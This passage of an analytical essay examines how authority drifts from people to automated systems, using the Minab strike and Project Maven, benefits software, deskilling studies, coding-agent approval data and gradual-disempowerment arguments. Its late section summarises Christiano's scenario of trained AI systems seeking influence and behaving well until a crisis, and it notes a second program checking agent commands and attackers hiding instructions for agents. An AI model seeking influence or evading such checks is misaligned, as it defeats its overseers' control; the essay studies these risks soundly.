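In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. But the tool wasn't linked to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised by The Decoder. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the database. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. The Pentagon is years late in replacing it. A former analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, which maintains the database, told a Sky documentary that staff were supposed to recheck fully developed targets every three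 to five years but often didn't. Woodcock and Dorsey report that he also claimed leaders knew this and considered the upkeep acceptable.

Other checks might still have caught the mistake. US doctrine includes "target vetting", a test of whether the underlying intelligence is accurate, but makes it optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it isn't clear whether anyone began the optional vetting. Albergotti's sources said reviewers would normally look at a target again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something looked wrong, they could use software to compare old and new satellite images. Without such a comparison, they had little reason to doubt a record that listed the site as a base.

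CNN's sources make the lost note look less decisive. According to Cohen, critical databases carried warnings that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was severely out of date, and senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency". If so, the commanders knew that the list was likely to contain mistakes of this kind, even if they never heard about this particular school.

The Pentagon had also cut the staff who worked to prevent such mistakes. Around 200 people once worked on reducing civilian harm, but former personnel told ProPublica that about 90% of the programme was gone. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, although it later refilled "a handful" of posts for the Iran campaign. A full team would have mapped where civilians were and updated the no-strike list. Former officials believe this would have made a difference. They have an interest in saying so, but public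 maps had marked the building as a school since at least 2013, so a team that checked would have had a good chance of finding it.

An officer from outside Central Command submitted a first report on the investigation in April, but by late November the Pentagon had not published the findings. By early July it also hadn't ordered the usual third stage of damage assessment, in which analysts review all available imagery and intelligence. A US official told CNN that the investigation was intended to replace that stage. Other sources said that Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the investigators had learned from interviews. If so, commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran couldn't use it to avoid repeating the error.

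### How much of the blame belongs to AI

Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes. O'Connor lists over-reliance on AI, outdated intelligence and ignored warnings among the causes given in press reports.

Former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign told Albergotti that human analysts were to blame. They said the analysts had missed changes in the satellite images and had either overlooked public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because even an internet search could have revealed the school. Officials likewise told the New York Times in March that new technology was probably not the cause.

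Crootof thinks the main problem is a deeply flawed process for choosing targets, and that asking whether AI or people made the mistake misses it. In her view, AI can turn bad data into strikes faster and on a larger scale, but the military already knew how to prevent such mistakes and chose to dismantle the safeguards. She compares Minab to American strikes in Afghanistan in 2015 and 2021, which killed dozens of civilians but prompted no such debate about AI. Woodcock and Dorsey give AI a larger role. They argue that it sped up the use of faulty intelligence and left people fewer opportunities to question it, although it didn't create that intelligence.

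These explanations are more compatible than they sound. Bloomberg's finding weakens Albergotti's contrast between people and AI, but if a program recommends a site because a person mislabelled it, the program is passing on a human error. If the 2019 note had reached the database, the school would probably have come off the list. Without Maven, the school would still have been on the list. A slower campaign might have struck it anyway, on the first day or the thirtieth, or might have left someone time to look at a recent photograph.

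Crootof's explanation therefore has the best support so far, and the case that AI contributed rests mainly on speed. Maven's logs could change this assessment if they show whether the software moved the site up the list, how long reviewers had it open and whether their screens showed the age of the record. If Maven's single screen left out a warning that the older databases displayed, AI integration would have removed a safeguard as well as speeding up the process.

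Minab is also an awkward example of people losing control without noticing. If the commanders knew the data were old and went ahead to save time, they took a risk they had the authority to refuse. The analyst who noticed the change is a better example, because he or she did the job properly but the note had no effect on the outcome.

### More automated checks

Palantir responded to Minab by upgrading Maven to recheck its underlying intelligence before making a recommendation, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Keating's *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (2026). The Decoder reports that some experts hope software will compare targets with public sources such as Google Maps and send anything odd to a person.

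Such a comparison would probably have flagged the school. Whether it makes targeting safer overall depends on how people respond to having it. Suppose 10 of 1,000 records are wrong and human reviewers catch half of them, so 5 mistakes get through. An automated check that catches 90% would leave 1, even if the reviewers stopped looking.

But suppose 4 of the 10 mistakes don't appear in any public source, for example because families moved into an empty warehouse last week. The software catches 90% of the other 6, which leaves 4.6 mistakes on average, hardly better than before. If the reviewers keep catching half of what the software misses, 2.3 remain. Most of the benefit depends on people continuing to look for mistakes the software can't find, and a green mark beside each target gives them a reason to stop.

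Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent such harm, so they don't get them. He thinks the biggest risk is that nobody assesses the AI's effects afterwards, because the organisation then can't tell whether the tools are making things better or worse.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

AI can also mislead commanders before there is any target to approve. In spring 2026, an intelligence report circulating in the US military claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN in September, revealed that the report was false. An analyst had used AI to prepare it and misidentified the cargo. US forces prepared to board the ship,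 and military planes were already in the air when someone discovered the error. One source said the incident "almost started a war". CNN relied on four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

Nothing suggests that software decided to intercept the ship. The commanders could have refused, and the AI's output reached them through a human analyst. Their control was still poor, because they were responding to a cargo that didn't exist. Requiring human approval for the use of force wouldn't have helped, since the people giving approval would have read the same report.

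This may be a textbook example of automation bias, as Keating says, but he acknowledges that CNN's report didn't explain how the analyst used AI or how the error came to light. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford University, told him that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to feel confident in an assessment and harder to see its sources. It would be at least as useful to know which person or procedure caught the mistake, since that check worked.

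### Whether the software reduces civilian harm

Defenders of these systems say that they are fast and consistent, and that a human makes the final decision. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March 2026 that AI tools sift vast amounts of data in seconds so that leaders can "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Fast, repeated strikes also give the enemy less time to rebuild. On consistency, B. said that after the October 2023 attacks he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Retired general David Petraeus said in October 2026 that he believed a person had made the final decision at Minab. Albergotti compares the systems to self-driving cars, which have far fewer fatal accidents than human drivers, although a single crash can turn the public against them.

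The claim about speed is well supported, at least for the number of targets the military can hit. It is less clear that hitting more targets wins wars. By July Cooper had reportedly told Washington that Central Command had mostly exhausted its list of targets in Iran, yet the fighting continued in November. A program has the advantage of being more consistent than an angry or exhausted officer, but it also repeats its mistakes consistently. The officers in +972's investigation said that Lavender sometimes marked police officers and militants' relatives because their communications resembled those of militants. Having a person make the final decision protects civilians only if that person has the time and information to refuse.

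As with Meta's moderation models, targeting software can reduce mistakes per decision and still increase the total number of mistakes if it lets an air force carry out many more strikes.

Few outsiders have been able to test whether Maven makes strikes more accurate. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, tried to do so for the software's early use in Somalia, where US special forces received it in December 2017. He concluded that civilian harm increased when Maven was introduced and that there is no evidence that it reduced harm.

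The main obstacle is that the number of strikes that used Maven is classified. Outsiders can compare civilian harm before and after the software arrived, but they can't compare strikes that used it with strikes that didn't. Among other changes around that time, the Trump administration had loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia earlier in 2017, which could have increased civilian deaths even without AI. The analysis therefore gives good reason to doubt the claim that Maven is known to have protected civilians, but it doesn't show that Maven put them in more danger.

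Shabibi also describes a strike near the Syrian village of Barisha in 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said that they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. The commander decided to attack, but would not have faced that decision if Maven had not detected the vehicle.

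## How authority shifts when nobody decides to shift it

Project Maven began by labelling drone video and grew, through a series of upgrades, into a system that proposes targets and weapons. Each upgrade saved somebody time. Whether authority moved along with them is a separate question, and "gradual change" is too loose a definition to answer it. Authority drift has happened when all of these are true:

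- Real authority moved, so that people who used to be able to change outcomes can now change fewer of them.
- People adopted each step as something else, such as a speed-up, a new data feed or a staffing change.
- Nobody with the right to approve the total change considered it.

An automated step that moves no real authority only gives staff new tools. Managers who adopt a step in order to transfer decisions are delegating openly, as YouTube did in 2020 when it chose to let software remove more videos.

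The condition about the total excludes shifts that someone planned. A director who wants to automate a whole office might split the plan into harmless-looking steps so that the staff won't object. Authority still moves step by step, but she has considered the total and wants it, which makes this delegation by stealth. To a clerk it would look exactly like drift, and only the director's emails would show that she had planned it.

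### Function creep, practical drift and normalised deviance

Function creep happens when a tool or a set of data gains uses beyond its original one. For example, an office might collect addresses for posting letters and later search them for signs of fraud. People may still make every decision after such a change. Authority can also drift to a tool whose purpose stays the same. Credit scores were used to predict repayment in both 1995 and 2005, but by 2005 they had far more influence over who got a mortgage.

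The term "practical drift" comes from Snook's *Friendly Fire* (2000), a study of how two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing all 26 people on board. Investigators found no culprit in almost two years. Snook attributed the shootdown to practical drift, a "slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". Practice also drifts from procedure in aircraft maintenance, where departures from approved procedures remain a leading cause of maintenance-related accidents, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

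In authority drift, everyone may be following the procedures exactly. An auditor who compared practice with the manual would catch the drift Snook describes but could easily miss authority drift, because the manual gives the decision to the clerk and the clerk does sign it.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined "normalization of deviance" in her 1996 book on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers had seen damage to the rocket seals on earlier flights and came to treat it as acceptable because the shuttles kept returning safely. Normalization of deviance requires a warning sign that people learn to discount, but authority drift may give no warning, since each step can improve the average decision. If CNN's sources are right that commanders bypassed warnings about old data before the Minab strike, that case is closer to the pattern Vaughan described.

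### An office with 10,000 cases

Suppose a city office decides 10,000 applications for housing support a year. At first clerks read every file, and we generously assume that their judgement could alter the outcome of each one. Over the next five years the office makes four changes.

| Change | Reason given | Cases a clerk's judgement could alter | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 10,000 | 100% |
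| Software closes the simplest 30% of cases | Shorter waiting times | 7,000 | 70% |
| Forms arrive with a recommendation filled in, and clerks examine half of them afresh | Less typing | 3,500 | 35% |
| After staff cuts, clerks examine only a fifth of the forms afresh | Budget | 1,400 | 14% |
| Clerks must write reasons for overrides, and make half as many | Better records | 700 | 7% |

Clerks still examine 1,400 files a year, but they now let the result stand in half the cases where they would once have changed it. The figure of 700 therefore counts only half of those files. If clerks disagree with one recommendation in ten, they disagree with 140 a year and override 70 of them.

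The shares multiply ($0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.07$), which makes percentage points misleading. The rule on written reasons removes only seven points, so it looks minor to whoever approves it, yet it halves what was left. Counted in halvings, as for the hiring filters, the total reduction is 3.8. The automatic closures look most like handing decisions to a machine, but they account for the least, 0.5. The prefilled forms and the written reasons account for 1 each, and the staff cuts, which involved no new software, account for the most, 1.3.

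The office isn't necessarily making worse decisions. Each of the 3,000 closed cases may have had only one right answer, in which case the clerks lost nothing there and still control 10% of the cases that called for judgement. The recommendations may also be better than the clerks' own decisions were.

The automatic closure came closest to a decision to delegate, because someone knowingly agreed that software should settle those 3,000 cases. Nobody agreed to that for the other cases. The prefilled forms left every decision with the clerks, at least on paper. The budget committee never discussed software, and the rule on reasons was supposed to make the clerks more accountable. If the director had received a single proposal to leave clerks with a say in only 7% of cases, she would probably have asked for a legal opinion.

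There is also no exact share at which the clerks stopped being in charge, just as there is no exact number of grains at which a heap of sand stops being a heap. We can still know that authority moved without knowing on which day, because a vague boundary has clear cases on either side. So the lack of an exact line doesn't mean that no step needed special approval. Organisations often set exact thresholds for vague matters, such as the sum above which a purchase needs a second signature. The director could have asked to be told when the share fell below half, though a threshold of forty per cent would have worked equally well.

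How far the vagueness excuses someone depends on what they could have known. The IT manager who introduced the prefilled forms could not have known about the later cuts. The budget committee could have asked what the remaining clerks would stop doing. The director has the weakest excuse because she knew about all four changes and could have considered their combined effect at any time. Her fault, though, is failing to look rather than choosing the result.

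In some organisations, practice gets ahead of the people who are supposed to approve it. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 18 senior practitioners. One worked at a government ministry where 94% of staff used generative AI every day while colleagues were still writing the policies on it. This doesn't prove that any authority shifted, since the staff might mostly have used it to edit emails.

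### More cases and faster rivals

The simplest cause of drift is that the number of cases grows faster than the number of reviewers. If the caseload grows by 20% a year and the staff stays the same size, reviewers who once read every case can read only 48% of them after four years.

Automation also adds to the volume, because people do more of a task when it gets easier. Coding agents, which write and run software on a user's behalf, are a current example. According to Anthropic, the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub that show signs of them has more than doubled since late 2025. Vorwerck (2026) writes in *Running auto mode in production*, on the company's blog, that human review of every command "becomes the bottleneck" when sessions last for hours or run in parallel. She has a point, but calling review a bottleneck treats a check as a delay, and people can easily remove a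 delay without discussing what it was for.

Competition can also shift authority without anyone deciding to shift it. Suppose two lenders each take two days to answer because a person reads every file. One starts answering in ten minutes and wins the customers who accept the first offer they get, so the other does the same. Both managers think they are deciding about response times, but the lenders end up with roughly the same customers as before and without the two-day check.

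### Rules that programmers write

Engineers or vendors often set the thresholds and rules inside software, and may not realise that they are making policy. The classic account is *Technological Due Process* (2008), by the legal scholar Danielle Citron. It argues, in the words of a summary from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, that decision support systems "quickly become decision making systems".

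Her main example is the benefits system that Colorado launched in September 2004. State programmers had to translate the rules for food stamps and for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, into tables that software could apply. By April 2007 they had entered more than 900 incorrect rules. One denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income limits that no law authorised. Caseworkers reviewed the system's recommendations and issued the final decisions, but hundreds of thousands of decisions were still wrong.

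Citron explains how programmers can end up changing policy without any bad intent. Federal law limited unemployed adults without children to three months of food stamps, with six exceptions that referred to other exceptions. A programmer in a hurry might code the three-month limit and leave out the exceptions. Citron calls such systems "de facto delegations of rulemaking power" because they inadvertently give that power to people who have no authority to make policy. Administrators can't correct the changed rule if they can't see it.

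A missing menu option can also decide cases. In 2005, Florida's online benefits form had no option for a relative applying on a child's behalf, although state law entitled such relatives to apply. Caseworkers couldn't overrule the form because it was the only way to apply. In Massachusetts, the cost of automation influenced the law before anyone had written code, because IT specialists talked officials out of policies that would have been expensive to automate.

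The staff cuts in the invented office are realistic too. Florida cut the responsible department's staff by 43% after automating benefits, and Texas expected to cut 60% of its eligibility workers within two years.

### Blame and habit

Clerks who override software risk blame, just as loan officers do. Suppose a clerk thinks a recommendation is wrong with probability $p$. She values getting the case right at $s$, expects blame worth $b$ if she overrides and turns out to be mistaken, and loses $c$ in time spent writing reasons. Nobody will blame her for following the software. She overrides when

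$$(2p-1)\,s > (1-p)\,b + c.$$

Without blame or paperwork, she overrides whenever she is more than 50% sure that a decision is wrong. If $s$ and $b$ are both 10, she needs to be 67% sure, and if having to write down her reasons adds a burden of 2, she needs to be 73% sure. Between 50% and 73%, she passes decisions that she thinks are probably wrong. A record-keeping rule can therefore halve overrides without forbidding any.

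Habit can make people less attentive even when they have nobody to fear. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent, which asked for permission before running commands. Partway through, the experimenters replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Some of that decline may come from differences between testers, because those who approve everything unread get through more requests. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose.

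Ordinary users approve 97% of the agent's requests to run commands. Most commands are harmless, so this rate alone is weak evidence that users approve without checking. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, so they evidently can object when a decision seems worth their time.

### Doctors who worked with AI

People may also get worse at a task that software does for them. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting growths in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. It compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648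 unassisted ones from the three months after, all by the same 19 experienced doctors.

Working without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). On days with AI, they found at least one in 25.3% of patients. If these figures are taken at face value, introducing AI made the doctors worse at finding adenomas without it, and using it made up only about half of the loss. Trials comparing AI with unassisted doctors would then overstate its benefit if those doctors also use AI on other days.

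There are several reasons to be cautious about this result. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres filled the free slots from their waiting lists, so the number of examinations nearly doubled. The doctors were busier and may have been seeing different patients. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but in more than a third of cases they didn't know why the patient had come. Detection rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest, which chance alone tends to produce. Advanced adenomas matter most, and the number found per examination didn't change.

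Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over an average of 27 years. It seems more likely that the doctors' attention changed. An earlier experiment found that doctors' eyes travel less across the screen when AI is marking growths for them, and someone used to waiting for the mark may keep waiting when the AI is switched off. In a letter to the same journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer to call this "skill reallocation", meaning that doctors practise the automated part less and put their effort elsewhere. This becomes unsafe only if the hospital doesn't preserve the abilities it needs when the AI is absent or wrong. The Polish researchers replied that their work was meant to generate hypotheses.

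A Norwegian trial has since found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before the period and 27.2% after it, a difference that chance could easily explain. The rate for less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, which was not statistically significant either.

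The studies don't necessarily conflict. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI, while the Polish ones were switching back and forth, so the harm may be real but temporary. The Norwegian trial also left out growths under 5 mm, which may be the ones the Polish doctors missed. And experienced Norwegian doctors found no more growths with AI than without it, so perhaps they never relied on it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. Lost skill is therefore the least certain of these mechanisms. If it occurs, it makes drift self-reinforcing, because a person who has become worse at checking has less reason to check.

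### Coding agents and automatic approval

Usage data from coding agents record people giving up approvals almost as it happens. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people who had used its agent fewer than 50 times let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. The rise was gradual, which is consistent with people slowly coming to trust the tool.

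But experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversaw the agent but had switched from approving each action in advance to watching and stepping in. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more skeptical, noting that they "don't intervene much more often".

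If a turn contains 20 commands, a user who approves each one by hand gets 20 chances to object. A user who interrupts 9% of turns steps in about once every 220 commands, and not every interruption is a safety check. About a third supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Still, a user who watches and occasionally steps in could well catch more problems than one who approves all 20 requests without reading them.

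The curve could also rise without any individual changing. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by early 2026 was a very heavy user. Such people may have been more willing to let the agent run from the start.

Data from companies that build their own tools on Anthropic's models are less reassuring. People were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

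In March 2026 Anthropic offered an "auto mode", in which a second program checks each command in place of the user (*Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026)). It was optional until August, when it became the default for new sessions on most plans, and in October Anthropic announced the same for most of its Claude apps. The case for the change is strong. In the experiment with the 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped only 6 that auto mode had let through, so adding their checks would have raised the catch rate only to 89.6%. The developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that auto mode is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but he wants more independent evidence that it stops attackers who hide instructions in material the agent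 reads.

This change is open delegation by Anthropic, which named the decision it was moving, tested both options and announced the result, but it can still be drift at a customer. Suppose a software firm requires developers to approve every command, but its administrator never locked the setting. After 14 August, new sessions start in auto mode. The developers see a notice, but the manager who wrote the policy may not. Many developers had already gone further on their own. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for typed commands.

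### Why drift is hard to reverse

In the invented office, undoing one change achieves little. If the director drops the rule on written reasons, the clerks' share goes from 7% to 14%. If she rehires everyone instead, it reaches 17.5%. To get the share above half, she has to undo the prefilled forms, the staff cuts and the rule on reasons, and each of those changes has supporters who can point to real benefits.

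Someone who wants to reverse the shift may not know how decisions were made before it. Lindsay (2017) describes an American special operations unit in Iraq's Anbar province whose members freely copied and altered digital files to suit their own view of events. They usually couldn't state all their assumptions, and they lost track of where the data had come from. An organisation like that can't restore its earlier way of deciding because nobody can reconstruct it.

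Colorado found its mistakes partly because someone had been measuring its food stamp error rate, which was about 2.9% before the new system and 7.4% a year after the launch. Residents brought a class action, and the federal government demanded more than $10 million back for overpayments. Officials then spent heavily on finding and fixing the wrong rules, though the one affecting cancer patients took years. Florida settled a lawsuit by agreeing to let relatives apply. These fixes corrected the code but didn't change who or what held the real authority. Citron adds that if Colorado's failure had been less catastrophic, the wrong rules might have stayed hidden.

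People regained authority in a few of the cases described earlier. YouTube called back reviewers it had never dismissed, the Chinese lender hired new loan officers when its growth suffered, and Kentucky's judges returned to their old habits. Each time, someone still had the formal right to decide and could find people able to do the work. YouTube and the lender could also see their losses, in creators' appeals and missing customers, whereas an employer whose filter rejects good applicants can't see whom it has lost.

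### Which cases count as drift

| Case | Did real authority move? | Adopted as something else? | Did nobody entitled to approve the total consider it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit scores, 1995–2007 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Drift |
| Hiring grades that recruiters use as a filter | Yes | Yes | Probably | Probably drift |
| Facebook's moderation queue up to 2020 | Yes | Mostly | Unclear | Possibly drift |
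| Meta's language models, 2026 | Yes | No | No | Open delegation, with some drift |
| Lavender | Yes, by the officers' account | No | No | Open delegation |
| Maven | Unknown | Mostly | Unclear | Unproven |

Credit is the clearest of these cases. A score of 620 went from a prompt for closer review to something like a pass mark. Nobody had the authority to approve that change for the whole industry, so nobody was in a position to consider whether to approve it. Fannie Mae later decided openly to adopt a minimum score, and then to drop it.

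In hiring, whether anyone decided to shift authority depends on the employer. If a company's recruiters have got used to opening only the "strong" applications, authority has probably shifted without a decision, unless a manager looked at how many files go unread and accepted it. The plaintiffs in the Workday case don't have to prove whether anyone made that decision, so the lawsuit may end without establishing it.

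The same executives oversaw all of Facebook's earlier changes and may have seen where the changes were leading, even though the sequence looks like drift. If they did, it was closer to delegating authority in secret, or at least without seeing a need to mention it.

Lavender is the more alarming of the two military cases, but it is less likely to be an example of drift. According to the officers, the Israeli army authorised staff to adopt Lavender's lists, which was a decision to delegate, however bad. Maven's growth looks much more like drift from outside, but no public record shows how often reviewers rejected its recommendations, either in its first years or in 2026. Without that record, we can't tell whether commanders lost any authority or just got their information faster.

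## Whether many small delegations add up to a loss of human control

A housing office whose clerks can alter only 7% of its decisions is a problem for one city. Some researchers think that enough offices, lenders, platforms and armies in the same position could become a problem for humanity. Their reasoning comes down to five premises:

1. Automated pipelines take real authority away from people, one stage at a time.
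2. Nobody reviews the total.
3. After a time, people can't take the authority back.
4. If this happens across economies, states and militaries, people lose the ability to steer what matters to them.
5. That is disastrous unless the systems reliably serve people.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe a similar chain, which runs from a transfer of authority to permanent disempowerment. They stress that delegation alone doesn't get anyone to the end of it, because people may keep the right to decide, alternatives to the system and institutions that can change the arrangement. Evidence for one link also isn't evidence for the next. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, should give the whole argument only a 33% chance. (For a disaster of this size, that would still be alarming.)

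### Earlier versions of the argument

*The Threat of Algocracy*, a 2016 paper by the philosopher John Danaher, popularised a name for the early part of this process. Danaher defines an algocracy as a system of government in which algorithms collect and organise the information behind decisions, and so limit what the people in the system can do. He borrowed the term from the sociologist A. Aneesh, who contrasted algocracies with markets, where prices constrain people, and bureaucracies, where laws do. Danaher explicitly sets aside the idea of computers seizing power. His example is a tax authority that might start by using software to recommend whom to audit and end up with software that issues court summonses by itself.

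Danaher worries more about opacity than secrecy. People may be unable to follow an algorithm's reasoning even if they can see all of it. He adapts an argument by the political philosopher David Estlund. If good outcomes make a decision procedure legitimate, and some group is better than everyone else at reaching them, it seems that this group should rule. Danaher replaces the group with algorithms. He thinks legitimacy also depends on whether people can understand and contribute to the decisions that bind them, so rule by algorithms could produce better decisions than people do and still deprive them of that ability. Resisting it would mean giving up the better decisions, but he also doubts that people can find a satisfactory way to live with it.

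In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from the goals people care about. Reducing reported crimes, for example, is easier to measure than preventing crime. Machine learning tries many strategies and keeps those that score well, so it widens the gap between the two. A police force that optimises for few complaints will at first prevent crime, but eventually it may do better by suppressing complaints. For a while, people notice such failures and choose better measures. As the systems get more complicated, choosing the measures also comes to depend on trial and error, and human reasoning has less and less effect on where society goes. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper" and thinks there may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

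*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives the fullest version of this argument. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well today for two reasons. The first is that people influence them explicitly, by voting or choosing what to buy. The second is that these systems need human labour and thinking, which gives people an implicit influence that is easy to overlook because every society has had it. For example, a government that depends on income tax has a reason to keep its workers healthy, and one that relies on soldiers and clerks has to give orders that enough of them are willing to carry out.

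Automating a decision pipeline reduces this second kind of influence. If the city in the housing example wanted to cut thousands of families off unlawfully, it would once have needed dozens of clerks to process the cases, and some would have refused, stalled or called a journalist. Each stage that software takes over no longer needs a willing person. The clerks' ability to refuse was never in their job descriptions, so nobody would list its loss among the drawbacks of automating their work.

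Kulveit and colleagues add that losses in one area spread to the others, since money buys political influence and culture shapes what voters and customers want. *Position* (Kulveit et al., 2025), the version published at a machine learning conference, describes the end point as an "effectively irreversible loss of human influence over crucial societal systems".

### Why the AI needn't be hostile or superintelligent

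In the second part of Christiano's essay, training produces systems that seek influence and score well because that helps them get it. These systems behave well until some crisis, then stop doing so. The five premises don't rely on this separate route to disaster. Kulveit and colleagues also don't assume a sudden jump in ability or any coordinated plan among AI systems. It is enough that software becomes cheaper or faster than people at one task after another, and that organisations which keep people in those tasks lose out to those that don't.

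The early premises hold even for systems that aren't AI in the modern sense. The benefits system that Colorado launched in 2004 was a set of tables, but it still moved part of the state's rulemaking from legislators to programmers. Sienicki and Sienicki make the related point that fairly limited systems can be hard to control when organisations use them on a large scale or connect them to important decisions.

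The premise about whole economies and states is more demanding. For automation to make a government indifferent to its citizens, AI would have to do most of the work that makes them useful to the state, including policing and fighting, rather than just filter job applicants. It wouldn't have to be far better than people at any of this work, but it would have to be good enough at nearly all of it.

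### Worse decisions, concentrated power and no one in control

People who worry about losing control to automation may have any of three outcomes in mind:

| Outcome | What goes wrong | Who could still change it | Example from the cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse decisions | Software makes more or worse mistakes than people did | The organisation, once it notices | YouTube's wrongful removals in 2020 |
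| Concentrated power | Decisions serve the few people who set the rules | Those few people | Meta's leaders, who rely less on thousands of moderators to interpret their policy |
| No one in control | No person or group can change the results, even if they want to | Nobody | None |

Power can become concentrated without humans losing control. A ruler with excellent software might make far fewer mistakes than the old civil service while holding far more power. On any given question, the two problems even exclude each other, because if a few executives can steer the system, somebody controls it. Evidence that Meta's leaders now get their way more reliably should make us worry more about concentrated power and less that nobody is in charge.

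### Whether authority passes to software or to other people

The cases strongly support the premise that automated pipelines take authority from the people who used to decide. It is less clear that this authority passes to software. In Colorado it went to programmers, in mortgage lending largely to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and in hiring partly to vendors. A credit score has no goals, and whoever sets the cut-off can change it.

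Tom Davidson develops this objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the most detailed critique of Kulveit and colleagues. He argues that the convincing versions of their story either involve misaligned AI, which doesn't pursue what people want, or end with power concentrated among humans. He grants that most people could lose their influence, but he can't see how the presidents of the United States and China and the heads of the top AI companies would lose theirs, since they would have truthful AI advisers to warn them and are few enough to make a deal. He guesses that a scenario in which everyone loses power even though AI is technically aligned is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

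Kulveit replied in the comments that "aligned" can mean several things, and that people could still lose control gradually even if an AI did what its developer wanted and resolved conflicts in a way that wasn't terrible. He expects institutions to have AI that is loyal to the institution rather than to whoever formally runs it. He says the person at the top of a large company or state often serves it more than they control it. His example is the United Kingdom, where officials do a great deal in the name of a king who decides almost none of it. Customs officers have collected revenue for the Crown since about the thirteenth century, and the early kings had a lot of say in how to spend it.

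Another commenter objected that British kings lost their power in ways that were easy to notice. In the commenter's account, Parliament's side executed Charles I and overthrew James II, and later monarchs gave up what power remained after seeing what happened to Louis XVI in France. The commenter did see a parallel in culture, since some aristocrats were persuaded by reading witty commoners who argued for giving commoners more power.

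Davidson also asked why the leaders wouldn't notice that the AI served the institution rather than them, and change its goals. Part of the answer, at the scale of a single company, is that Meta's executives can rewrite the bullying policy whenever they like, but none of them can know how a model applies it to a million jokes in Portuguese, so they can't correct a change in the policy's meaning that nobody reports to them. This limits their control but doesn't end it. In every case examined so far, some identifiable group could have changed the outcome by changing a threshold, a contract or an order, which supports Davidson. The premise holds if it means that authority leaves the people who used to decide, but the cases don't show that it leaves people altogether.

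### Whether anyone reviews the total

Several organisations did consider how much they were delegating in total. Meta announced what it was handing over, Anthropic tested automatic approval against human approval before making it the default, and Israeli officers said their army had authorised them to adopt Lavender's lists.

However, each of them looked only at its own pipeline. An employer can find out whom its filter rejects, but it doesn't see which of those applicants every other customer of the same vendor also rejects. A regulator could in principle add up the effects across a whole industry. The European Union's moderation database is one of the few serious attempts to do this, but platforms fill it in so inconsistently that the totals are hard to interpret.

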